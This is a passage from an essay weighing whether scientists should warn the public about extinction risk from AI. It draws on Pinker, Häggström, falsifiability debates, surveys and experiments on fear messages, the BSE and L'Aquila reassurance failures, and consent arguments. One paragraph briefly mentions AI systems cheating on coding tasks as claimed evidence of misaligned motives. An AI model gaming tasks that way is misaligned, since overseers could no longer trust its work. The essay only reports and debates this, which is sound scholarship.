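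The sources disagree about how many essays the judges considered. Kant in the Classroom's *Academy of Sciences Essay Contests* gives 33, of which 20 answered no and 13 yes. Décultot, who follows the historian Hans Adler, gives 30. Even if the three missing essays all answered no, the "no" answers would still lead 17 to 13. The judges apparently thought better of the affirmative essays, rating seven of them as good and only four of the negative ones.

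Décultot treats the divided prize as a precaution against political trouble rather than a ruling that both answers were equally convincing. She says that the academicians chose to divide it "from the outset", though her footnote dates the decision to 25 May 1780, about a week before they announced the winners. As a further precaution, the king excluded any essay that attacked a government. The result is therefore poor evidence of what the academicians thought, but the essays clearly show that educated people of the time were divided.

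This history weakens Häggström's appeal to the Enlightenment but doesn't help Pinker much. The prize question was about people who know the truth and let others believe something false. A government that privately feared extinction but told its citizens there was no danger would need Castillon's argument for deception to justify itself. Pinker doesn't need it, because he tells the public what he believes. The Academy also printed the two winning essays together, so anyone who read French could read the arguments for and against deceiving the people.

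### Freedom to speak and the duty to amplify

Pinker can accept everything Mill wrote in defence of free speech and still recommend restraint. My freedom to say something places no duty on you to repeat it. An editor who turns down an article about superintelligence, perhaps to run a better one about nuclear weapons, hasn't silenced its author, who can publish it elsewhere. Mill also thought that the setting matters. In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, he would let a newspaper print that corn dealers starve the poor, but would allow punishment for someone who says so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Warnings about AI are seldom anything like incitement, and Pinker doesn't want anyone punished for them. But if the setting can matter enough to justify punishment, a writer may also consider who is listening and how they will take it.

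Reason also requires a sense of proportion. Devdatt Dubhashi, a computer scientist in Gothenburg, made this point well when he asked his opponent Häggström on Facebook whether one must really compute the probability of every crazy scenario before saying that other things are more pressing (reported in Häggström's 2017 blog post *Vulgopopperianism*). Surely one need not, because people can imagine endless catastrophes, and a newspaper that gave each of them a fair hearing would have no room for anything else.

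Dubhashi had compared the fear of an AI catastrophe to the fear that the particle collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the world. Häggström replied that two physicists, Giddings and Mangano, had studied the black hole risk and given strong reasons for thinking the probability of disaster small. He said that nobody had done the same for AI, and that people who dismissed the danger had only a hunch.

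I think Häggström is right about this

His reply also makes clear when restraint is reasonable. We can ignore the collider without doing the physics ourselves because other people did it and published their reasons. Some scenarios are too silly to need even that scrutiny, but the AI catastrophe isn't one of them, if only because some of the people who build the systems are worried about it.

### Can anyone test a claim about extinction?

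Some critics object that claims about extinction aren't scientific, so nobody can examine the danger in this way. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this objection in a June 2023 essay for his firm, a16z. He asked, "What would falsify the hypothesis?" and how we would know that we were getting into a danger zone. He complained that believers mostly reply, "You can't prove it won't happen!"

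Grba (2025), an artist and scholar from Belgrade, gives a more careful version in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a survey of speculation about AI. Grba agrees with Pinker that nobody can calibrate forecasts of a unique event, and adds that we have no definition of intelligence precise enough to measure how close a machine has come to it. Grba concludes that most such speculation has no legitimate place in policy-making.

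Andreessen's question draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it. In an example Popper's followers often use, one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans refutes the claim that a non-white swan exists somewhere. *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* (Norton, 2025) rejects the criterion altogether. Häggström considers it a valuable part of how we think about science and objects only to a naive use of it.

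Häggström coined the word "vulgopopperian" for a person who finds some asymmetry between two competing hypotheses that puts the whole burden of proof on the one they dislike, and then takes the other for granted until the disliked one is conclusively proved. His example was a 2016 seminar by Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin, another colleague in Gothenburg, where the competing hypotheses concerned whether superintelligence is within reach of human technology before 2100. According to Häggström, Lappin and Dubhashi treated a superintelligence like the non-white swan, as something we may assume is out of reach until someone exhibits one.

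Häggström then imagined someone making the opposite argument. This person says that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be a definite obstacle, such as a theorem showing that only blind search through an astronomical number of candidates could find a superintelligent design. Until somebody demonstrates the obstacle, we must assume that superintelligence is coming. This argument is plainly unreasonable, and Häggström's point is that the original is unreasonable in the same way. We should start with no presumption for either hypothesis and weigh the evidence for both.

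This is a good answer to the demand for conclusive proof, but it shows less than Häggström's readers might think. His two hypotheses concern whether anyone can build a superintelligence by 2100, and neither implies that it would kill us. Lappin and Dubhashi could also agree that neither hypothesis should be presumed true and still argue that the evidence favours their side.

Andreessen's question about falsifiability has a simple literal answer. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares titled their recent book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and we could refute that claim by building a superintelligence and surviving. Andreessen's own claim that AI will not destroy the world is also falsifiable, but nobody would survive to see it refuted. Because the decisive test of either claim could kill everyone, we need predictions that we can check before anyone builds a superintelligence.

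Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, ask for exactly this. They run the AI company Mechanize, so they have a stake in the dispute, and they begin by noting that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They want Yudkowsky and Soares to offer a theory of how training shapes an AI's goals that predicts something about today's systems, not to produce an unfriendly superintelligence. They call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee how easily developers would get language models to behave in a friendly way, then said their theory had always been compatible with this.

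The demand is fair, and anyone who warns the public should try to meet it. But the rest of the essay conflicts with its title. Barnett and colleagues argue that the theory most naturally predicts that AI would plot to kill everyone, yet millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it doing so. They add that the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite as evidence of alien motives, such as cheating on coding tasks, looks distinctly human. If such observations count against the theory, it is at least partly testable, and their real complaint is the ordinary scientific one that it has done badly in the tests.

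In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) offer some evidence that the wider dispute is of the same kind. They used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. The guests drew 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Opponents rarely disagreed about present facts, and differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology and both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will grow and whether we could recover from a failure.

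Koçak and colleagues didn't assess who was right, and the guests of one podcast may not be typical. It can also be impossible to check a forecast until it is too late to act on it. Still, evidence can change people's minds about causes and forecasts more easily than it can change their values, so discussion could narrow the disagreement.

Even if the objection succeeded, it wouldn't be a reason for silence. Andreessen concludes that extreme beliefs shouldn't determine the future of laws and society, and elsewhere in the same essay he attacks restrictions on speech. Grba wants speculations about AI to face "socially inclusive and democratically framed" scrutiny from many disciplines. This scrutiny should be sceptical but open to potential breakthroughs. Grba has little patience with people who worry about superintelligence, but isn't far from Häggström on whether to discuss their claims in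 public.

### Did Pinker represent the experts fairly?

Pinker's restraint rests on his judgement that the danger is imaginary, so it matters how carefully he examined it. In 2018 Phil Torres published a long rebuttal of the chapter on existential threats in Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*, followed by a shorter attack in the online magazine Salon in January 2019. Torres mainly complained that Pinker's quotations misrepresented the people he quoted, and ended the Salon piece by inviting readers to comb the book for more errors, "perhaps intentionally concealed". Pinker replied, in a letter that the biologist Jerry Coyne printed on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, that the disputed quotations were apt sayings and that he hadn't attributed any position to the people he quoted.

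This is a good answer for some of them. Pinker borrowed the writer Eric Zencey's remark that "there is seduction in apocalyptic thinking", and used it to make the same point Zencey had made. Zencey believes that we are heading for disaster, but he confirmed to Pinker that he had warned against the seduction, and added that this "doesn't make it wrong".

The answer doesn't work for Stuart Russell, because Pinker did attribute a position to him by listing him among the AI experts who publicly doubt that advanced AI threatens an existential catastrophe. In the letter Pinker defended the listing by quoting Russell's words "there are reasons for optimism" and pointing to the five ways of managing the risk that Russell went on to give. Häggström pointed out in a blog post on 30 January 2019 that the words come from a short 2015 essay in which Russell treats the risk as a real concern, and that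 they introduce a list of things we could do to avert it. Russell's proposals for averting the risk don't show that he doubts it.

Pinker makes the familiar argument that no competent engineer would leave out the precautions. Even his food processor, he wrote, has a safety guard. But this is Pinker's own reason for doubting the danger, and it doesn't make Russell a sceptic. The mistake is more serious than a misplaced aphorism because most readers can't survey the field and depend on such lists to learn what the experts believe. A reader who trusted Pinker's list would have been misled about the views of one of the best-known researchers it names.

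Torres had hinted that Pinker was deliberately concealing something, and Pinker's letter also accused Torres of trying to make a career out of warning people about AI. Neither accusation bears on what Russell thinks. The exchange was bad-tempered, but it did what Merton wanted organised scepticism to do. The charges, the reply and Häggström's answer to the reply were all public, and anyone could check Russell's essay to see who was right.

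### Which silences conflict with openness

Suppressing discussion of the risk conflicts with scientific openness whether or not the risk is real, because John Stuart Mill's arguments for free discussion apply to false opinions as well as true ones. Contempt can have the same effect as a ban if it makes researchers afraid to raise the subject.

Withholding information conflicts with scientific openness when other people need that information to judge the danger, unless it consists of technical details that would help someone cause the catastrophe. A private hunch is a harder case, because Merton's norm of sharing covers findings, and a hunch isn't a finding. But an expert who fears the worst and tells an interviewer that all is well goes beyond keeping quiet and deceives the public, which Castillon argued can be useful in his answer to the Berlin Academy's prize question. An expert whom nobody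 has asked is freer to say nothing.

Restraint is compatible with openness if those who practise it give their reasons, describe their opponents' views accurately and leave others free to speak. Pinker has given his reasons at length and has argued with his critics in public. He described Russell's view wrongly, which is a failure of scholarship and doesn't amount to silence. So I don't think Häggström's charge of inconsistency succeeds against Pinker himself

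, although he was right that Pinker had looked at the danger too quickly.

The charge is stronger against a policy of everyone keeping quiet than against one scientist doing so. One physicist can ignore the black holes because two others studied them, but if all physicists had reasoned that way, nobody would have known whether the collider was safe. Likewise, a scientist who is unsure about AI may reasonably spend her time on malaria. But if every unsure scientist keeps quiet, the question stays open, and the public may conclude from their silence that there is nothing to discuss.

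## Do warnings make people anxious or fatalistic, and would that justify silence?

Pinker favours restraint partly because he thinks warnings harm the people who hear them, however carefully anyone has examined the danger. One harm is distress. In his *Globe and Mail* essay he complains that writers on technological risk rarely consider "the cumulative psychological effects of the drumbeat of doom". He borrows the phrase "collapse anxiety" from the journalist Gregg Easterbrook, who thinks the fear that civilisation may implode is a major reason why Americans aren't happier. The other harm is fatalism. Pinker says the greatest danger of all is that reasonable people will decide humanity is finished and stop trying to save it.

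Distress and fatalism don't always go together. A woman who loses sleep over a lump in her breast may go to the doctor because she is worried. Fatalism would be the more serious harm, because a warning that makes people give up defeats its purpose.

### The survey Pinker relies on

To show that people give up, Pinker cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. He reports that most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looks grim and that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love". The figure is correct, but the survey found much more.

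Randle and Eckersley (2015), in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, surveyed 2,073 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia through a commercial online panel. Participants rated, from 0 (almost no chance) to 10 (practically certain), how likely it was that our existing way of life would end in the next 100 years, and how likely it was that humans would be wiped out. Fifty-four per cent put the chance of losing our way of life at 50 per cent or more, and 24 per cent put the chance of extinction that high. Participants then rated their agreement with six statements that the researchers had written to express nihilism, fundamentalism and activism. They could agree with as many as they liked.

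The table gives the percentage who agreed with each statement, split by how likely people thought each disaster was.

| Statement (shortened) | End of our way of life: under 50% | 50% or more | Extinction: under 50% | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The future is grim, so look after ourselves and those we love | 42 | 52 | 44 | 60 |
| Enjoy life now and don't worry about the world's future | 35 | 33 | 32 | 38 |
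| We face a final conflict between good and evil | 27 | 44 | 29 | 58 |
| We need to return to traditional religious teachings | 31 | 39 | 31 | 47 |
| We need to transform our worldview and way of life | 77 | 79 | 78 | 77 |
| Hope rests with a global movement for a fairer world | 70 | 66 | 69 | 65 |

Pinker's majority is the 52 per cent in the top row. But 79 per cent of the same people agreed that we need to transform our way of life to create a better future. Together the figures come to 131 per cent, so at least 31 per cent must have agreed with both statements. Many people who wanted to look after their families therefore wanted to change the world as well. Pinker sums up the fatalist's attitude as "Eat, drink and be merry, for tomorrow we die!" The closest statement is the one about enjoying life now, and people who expected our way of life to end were no more likely than others to agree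 with it.

The answers about extinction support Pinker's argument better. People who thought extinction likely were 16 points more inclined to look after their own and 6 points more inclined to enjoy life and not worry, but they were about as likely as everyone else to say that the world must change. The widest gap in the table concerns the final conflict between good and evil, which suggests that some people who expected extinction were thinking of the Book of Revelation rather than scientific warnings.

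Even the gap that Pinker needs is hard to interpret. The statement he quotes begins with the claim that the future looks grim, so anyone who expects the end has already agreed with half of it. The survey measured people's beliefs, not which warnings they had heard, and included no questions about AI. A gloomy person may give gloomy answers to both questions, and someone who has lost interest in public life may expect the worst for that reason. We can't tell from a correlation which of these happened.

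The survey offers only weak evidence that bleak expectations go with distress. Randle and Eckersley gave everyone a standard questionnaire about stress in the past month. Stress had a correlation of 0.05 with the expectation that our way of life will end, which amounts to about a quarter of one per cent of shared variation. Its correlation with the expectation of extinction was 0.15, or about 2 per cent. For personal worries such as health, money and loneliness, the correlation was 0.455, or about 21 per cent. Randle and Eckersley still share some of Pinker's concern. They think a loss of hope can erode people's faith in society and leave them to fall back on their own resources, but they describe the evidence that bleak expectations damage health as "largely correlational and conjectural".

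Torres answered Pinker's passage in the second part of *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter “Existential Threats”*. Fear can cripple people, Torres wrote, but it can also be "a great motivator", and Easterbrook gives no evidence that collapse anxiety explains American unhappiness. Perhaps worrying about the end of the world leads people to fly less, or to vote for politicians who think beyond the next election. Torres also reported being inspired to study these risks by fear for the future. Torres is right about Easterbrook, but someone who studies catastrophes for a living is hardly typical. Like Pinker's survey, the example also doesn't compare people who heard a warning with similar people who didn't.

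### Experiments with frightening messages

Psychologists have made that comparison for decades, mostly with warnings about health. In a 1965 experiment at Yale, Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave students pamphlets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. Some students also received a map showing the health centre and were asked to plan when they would go. About 28 per cent of these students got vaccinated, compared with 3 per cent of those given only a pamphlet. The more frightening pamphlets did not change these rates. Some fear still seemed necessary, because the map and planning instructions had no effect on students who did not receive a pamphlet.

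Kim Witte, a communication researcher, later proposed an explanation. People who feel threatened ask themselves whether they can do anything about the danger. If they think they can, they try to control it, and if they think they can't, they try to control their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is nonsense. When Witte and Mike Allen pooled the available experiments in 2000, they found that frightening messages changed behaviour most when they also described an effective remedy, and provoked the most defensive reactions when they didn't.

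This partly supports Pinker, but a larger review supports him less. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, totalling more than 27,000 participants. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by a modest average of 0.29 standard deviations. Messages that told people what to do worked better, but the researchers found no conditions in which frightening people backfired.

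Most of these experiments dealt with things an individual can do, such as getting a vaccination or wearing a seat belt. Climate change is a closer comparison with AI, because no individual can stop it. A 2024 study by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested eleven kinds of message on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. In Scientific American's *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here's How to Stimulate Climate Action*, researchers who ran the study explained that gloomy messages work for some purposes and fail for others. Gloomy messages were the best at getting people to share climate information on social media. But when participants could do a tedious task to have real trees planted, those who had read the gloomy messages did less of it than the control group.

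That is the best experimental evidence for Pinker's worry, although putting slightly less effort into a dull task is much milder than despair. Other emotional messages may have little effect. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,654 American parents read letters about climate change from an imagined future. The letters made parents more concerned for the people in them, but had no detectable effect on support for climate policies or on donations.

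Few researchers have tested warnings about extinction from AI. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment that Johanna ran for an Oxford master's dissertation, with 1,200 Americans randomly assigned to groups. One group read a frightening article about catastrophic risk from AI, another a hopeful article about efforts to reduce it, and a third an article that moved from fear to hope, while a control group read none of them. The frightening article raised from 2 per cent to 9 per cent the share of people who gave the risk of extinction the highest possible rating.

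Compared with people who had read nothing, readers of the frightening article were more willing to support a federal AI regulator and a six-month pause in development, and to look for more information or talk about the risk. If fear had made them fatalistic, they should have been less willing. The hopeful article produced the highest support for regulation, though its lead over the other two articles was not statistically significant. Its readers thought regulation was more likely to work, which fits Witte's theory.

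People reported these intentions just after reading, and people often fail to do what they intend. Each mood also had only one article, so something else about the articles might explain the differences. Johanna admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses and asks readers to treat the results with caution, but the results point away from fatalism.

A smaller study points the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after a lecture event at Harvard. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, but they also agreed more strongly that the risk should be a global priority, so becoming more pessimistic didn't make them care less. However, the study had no control group, and an audience whose average estimate was already about 50 per cent is not representative of the public.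 One co-author, Nate Soares, has spent years trying to convince people of the danger.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) accept that extinction is possible and want the public to demand regulation, but they reached a less encouraging conclusion in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, drawn at random from a list of eighteen, and asked which message in each set would most motivate them to act and which would least. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction ranked last. The researchers think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate a takeover by machines to anything in their own lives.

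A ranking like this can't show that a message discourages people, because one message has to come last even if all eighteen would move people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues also concede that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, changed public opinion, which they attribute to memories of bombed cities. Their result gives campaigners a reason to talk more about jobs. But a campaigner who fears extinction and mentions only jobs is withholding the main reason for the campaign, and people who support a law because of jobs may lose interest once their jobs seem safe.

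### How worried people are, and what they do about it

Whatever effect warnings have, most Americans have already heard them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38 per cent are very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. "Could potentially" sets a low bar, and people can be somewhat concerned without being distressed. But other surveys also find widespread unease. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five surveys of randomly recruited participants, all of which found more negative than positive views of AI. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned.

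Roser left out polls of volunteers who sign up online, because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3 per cent. Online studies with more cheerful findings call for the same caution. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes one, which found that people who were less neurotic and less lonely took a more favourable view of AI's impact. This could mean that fear of AI makes people anxious, but anxious people may also be more afraid of AI, as they are of many other things.

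Research on climate change offers better evidence of distress. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. About 45 per cent said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives, and 56 per cent agreed that humanity is doomed. The survey couldn't separate the effect of warnings from the effects of floods, heatwaves and disappointment with governments. Even so, believing that humanity is doomed probably makes some people miserable, and hearing the same about AI will probably distress some young people too.

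The evidence on how people respond is clearer, and it suggests that they neither panic nor give up. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports another 2026 poll, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI is developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. About eight in ten said it is extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. People who thought nothing could be done would have little reason to give these answers.

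But supporting a safety standard in a poll takes little effort. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, contrasts such polls with what people do. In October 2025, 53 per cent of Americans told the pollster YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity, while 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them helpful. Four months later, about 300 people joined a march in London that its organisers called the largest protest yet about AI safety. This gap, which the author treats as a puzzle, may exist because most people never join a march about anything, and few know what else they could do about superintelligence.

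People can live with very dark expectations without acting on them. The journalist Stephen Beech reported that nearly a third of 1,409 Americans surveyed expected the world to end in their lifetime, and presumably most of them still go to work and pay their bills. The same expectation can also lead to opposite behaviour, since the survey's researchers note, according to PsyPost, that some doomsday movements in history started revolutions while others waited passively for the end. University at Buffalo's *Study links climate anxiety to social media use* (2025) reports that people who believed climate change would bring down society were more likely than others to support radical action such as sabotage, whereas people who were merely distressed about the climate were not. Support for sabotage is a serious worry, but it also counts against the claim that dark expectations make people fatalistic.

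People also don't simply absorb whatever warnings they hear. The share of American liberals who worry that AI will end humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Over the same three years of headlines, the share among conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent.

The evidence is therefore much stronger that warnings distress at least some people than that they make people fatalistic. Distress counts against speaking in the break-even calculation. The remaining question is whether it is the kind of harm that entitles anyone to keep the danger from the public.

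### What doctors used to tell cancer patients

Doctors once thought that the risk of distressing patients justified silence. In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken published a survey of 219 doctors at a Chicago hospital, in which 90 per cent preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer, mostly to protect their hope. In 1979 Dennis Novack and colleagues published the results of giving the same questionnaire to staff at a university hospital in Rochester, New York, and 97 per cent preferred to tell patients.

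Only 264 of the 699 doctors whom Novack approached replied, and perhaps the frank ones were keener to answer, but that could not account for a reversal on this scale. In both surveys, doctors said they based their policy mainly on clinical experience. Yet if experience had shown the older doctors that the truth crushes patients, it should have shown the younger ones the same thing. Novack and colleagues concluded that doctors in both periods were acting on emotional conviction and not on properly designed research. As early as 1950, 89 of the 100 cancer patients Kelly and Friesen asked said they preferred knowing.

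The comparison with AI is imperfect. Cancer treatment improved between the two surveys, so doctors in the 1970s could more often offer a treatment plan along with the bad news. A diagnosis is also usually a fact, while extinction from AI is a possibility that experts dispute. And a doctor can ask a patient how much she wants to hear, which a newspaper can't do with its readers. Still, the history shows how easily a whole profession can spend years overestimating the harm of telling people the truth, because doctors who never tell their patients can't find out how those patients would have coped.

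### Panic and reassurance

Officials who keep quiet about dangers often say that they want to avoid panic. Sociologists have looked for panic in disasters since the 1950s and have found little. Lee Clarke, who told the Denver meeting that he would want to know about the asteroid, reviewed this research in 2002 and concluded that people in fires, floods and earthquakes rarely lose control and are more likely to help each other, including strangers. When hijackers flew planes into the World Trade Center in 2001, most people in the towers walked down the stairs in good order, and nearly everyone below the floors that the planes hit got out alive.

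This research mostly concerns emergencies that last minutes or days, and a danger that lasts for years may affect people differently. People can also overreact without panicking. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and well over 100,000 people left the wider area. The evacuation was costly and mostly unnecessary, but confused and contradictory official statements had given people good reason to doubt that officials were telling them the whole story.

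Reassurance can also do harm, as Britain learned from bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle. Through the late 1980s and early 1990s, ministers and officials told the public that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger on camera. In March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a human form of the disease from cattle, and 178 people in Britain have died of it.

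The public inquiry into BSE under Lord Phillips reported in 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials sincerely believed that the risk to humans was remote, and they were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry still judged the campaign of reassurance a mistake. When the truth came out, people felt betrayed and stopped trusting what the government told them about risk. The government had also failed to convey the possible danger to the people who enforced the precautions in slaughterhouses. Pinker's advice is uncomfortably similar, since he too is sincere, thinks the danger remote and worries about overreaction, though unlike the ministers he has no power over what the public hears.

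In L'Aquila, in central Italy, reassurance led people to stop taking a precaution against earthquakes. Small tremors had shaken the town for months when a laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, began to predict a large earthquake from measurements of radon gas. His method was not scientifically accepted, and one of his warnings caused a false alarm in the nearby town of Sulmona. On 31 March 2009 the national civil protection department sent a group of experts to L'Aquila. The department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that the tremors were a favourable sign because they were releasing energy, which is not what seismologists believe. He also agreed with the interviewer that people could relax with a glass of wine.

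Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. Some families in L'Aquila usually spent the night outdoors after strong tremors, and survivors later testified that their relatives had stayed in bed that night because of the reassurance. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 but upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for some of the deaths and gave him a suspended two-year sentence.

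Nobody could have predicted the earthquake, and the officials were right to reject Giuliani's method. But they responded to his false alarm by wrongly assuring people that they were safe. They could have said instead that a large earthquake was unlikely but possible, that nobody knew when one would come, and that old stone houses were dangerous.

In both cases, officials treated public alarm as the main danger. This gave them a motive to sound more certain than they were, and people who might have protected themselves didn't. These two cases can't show that reassurance is usually wrong, because reassurance that turns out to be justified doesn't lead to a public inquiry, so we mostly remember the failures.

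### The right to be told

Apart from whether warnings do more good than harm, one may think that people have a right to know about a danger that others impose on them, even if the knowledge makes them unhappy. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, illustrates this with a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it begins to open. The driver asks the family in the back seat whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes and carry a 1 per cent risk of killing them all. They refuse, but the driver did at least ask them, and Häggström notes that the heads of AI companies have hardly asked anyone.

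In medicine this right is informed consent, where a doctor explains the risks and the patient may refuse. Häggström doesn't think the rule applies to AI. If each of eight billion people could refuse, nobody could carry out a project that affects everyone, and most technical progress would stop. But if people can't refuse, they haven't really consented. He therefore argues for collective consent through elections in which the risk from AI is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

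That makes public discussion a condition of legitimate consent, because voters can't approve or reject a risk they haven't been told about. Experts may know better than voters how likely a catastrophe is, but they have no special knowledge of how much risk is worth taking, so they can't decide for voters. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction in return for AI's possible benefits, including protection from other dangers. Many people would find that outrageous, and no experiment could settle who is right.

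The public's right to be warned doesn't cover every disaster that can't be ruled out, and Häggström himself would dismiss a probability of one in 10³⁰. Someone convinced, as Bentley is, that superintelligence will never exist has nothing to disclose. The obligation to warn is strongest for people who believe the danger is substantial and are helping to create it.

A paternalist would reply that all this overrates what people can do with the information. Most of us will never work on alignment or run an AI company, and one vote rarely changes anything. If a warning only makes a person anxious, it seems kinder to warn just the people who can act. Medical practice gives this view some support, since good doctors don't force a prognosis on a patient who asks not to hear it.

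But the patient in that case has chosen for herself, whereas the paternalist would choose for everyone. It is also circular to hide a danger from people on the grounds that they can do nothing about it, since their ignorance is part of what stops them. One worried voter achieves little, but governments respond to millions of them and might be able to reduce this danger.

The paternalist's argument is much stronger for children. Pinker quotes the environmental communicator Elin Kelsey, who complains that we protect children from violent films but "think nothing of inviting a scientist into a second-grade classroom" to tell them the planet is ruined. A teacher doesn't wrong seven-year-olds by leaving superintelligence out of a lesson, because they can't vote, are poor judges of probability, and have adults who are responsible for worrying about such dangers for them.

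For adults, the risk of distress is a reason to word warnings carefully. The experiments favour warnings that include what governments and companies could do. A speaker who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent should also make clear that there is a 90 per cent chance of avoiding it, because "we are doomed" would be more frightening and less accurate. Having a right to be told about the risk does not oblige anyone to listen. Someone who has heard the warning can turn off the news if they would rather think about something else, but silence would take that choice away from them.

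## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from other dangers?

Even a warning that leaves people calm can do harm if it makes them neglect something worse. Pinker fears that people will neglect climate change and nuclear war. Other critics fear that they will neglect the harms AI already does. In 2023 the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna complained in Scientific American that management software was subjecting workers to wage theft while AI executives hinted at theoretical apocalypses at a meeting with President Biden. The *Nature* editorial of the same year, as quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

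The two groups are awkward allies because, if the public can feel only a limited amount of anxiety, as Pinker thinks, articles about biased software also leave less of it for other dangers.

### What might run out

Pinker's idea resembles the *finite pool of worry* hypothesis, which the psychologist Elke Weber developed. According to this hypothesis, people can worry only so much, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others.

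People's attention may be limited even if they can worry about several dangers at once. I can keep worrying about the climate while I read about a war, but I can't read about both at the same time, and an editor can't lead the front page with both.

Legislators' time and public money are also limited. Four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, put most weight on this in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine Noema. They wrote that governments pass only a certain number of laws each year and that academics can't study every risk at once. An asteroid could wipe us out, yet we spend little on deflecting one, because making that a global priority would take resources from more likely dangers such as climate change. They also think that laws designed for superintelligence may not suit other problems.

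Richards and colleagues don't want research on extinction to stop, and they admit that talk of a rogue superintelligence draws attention to AI safety. They object to ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But they also claim that attention to extinction may hamper work on known harms, while "the converse is not true". That can't be right if time is limited, because an hour that a legislator spends on deepfakes can't be spent on superintelligence. Their claim makes sense only if work on known harms also protects us from extinction, which they believe but would have to show.

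### The direct test

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 for their paper *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short introductory text. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

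Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If these headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, they should have lowered the ratings of those harms. The table shows how the ratings of immediate harms differed from the control group's.

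| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the *p*-value is below 0.05. Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to what the distraction argument predicts, although only the first is statistically significant.

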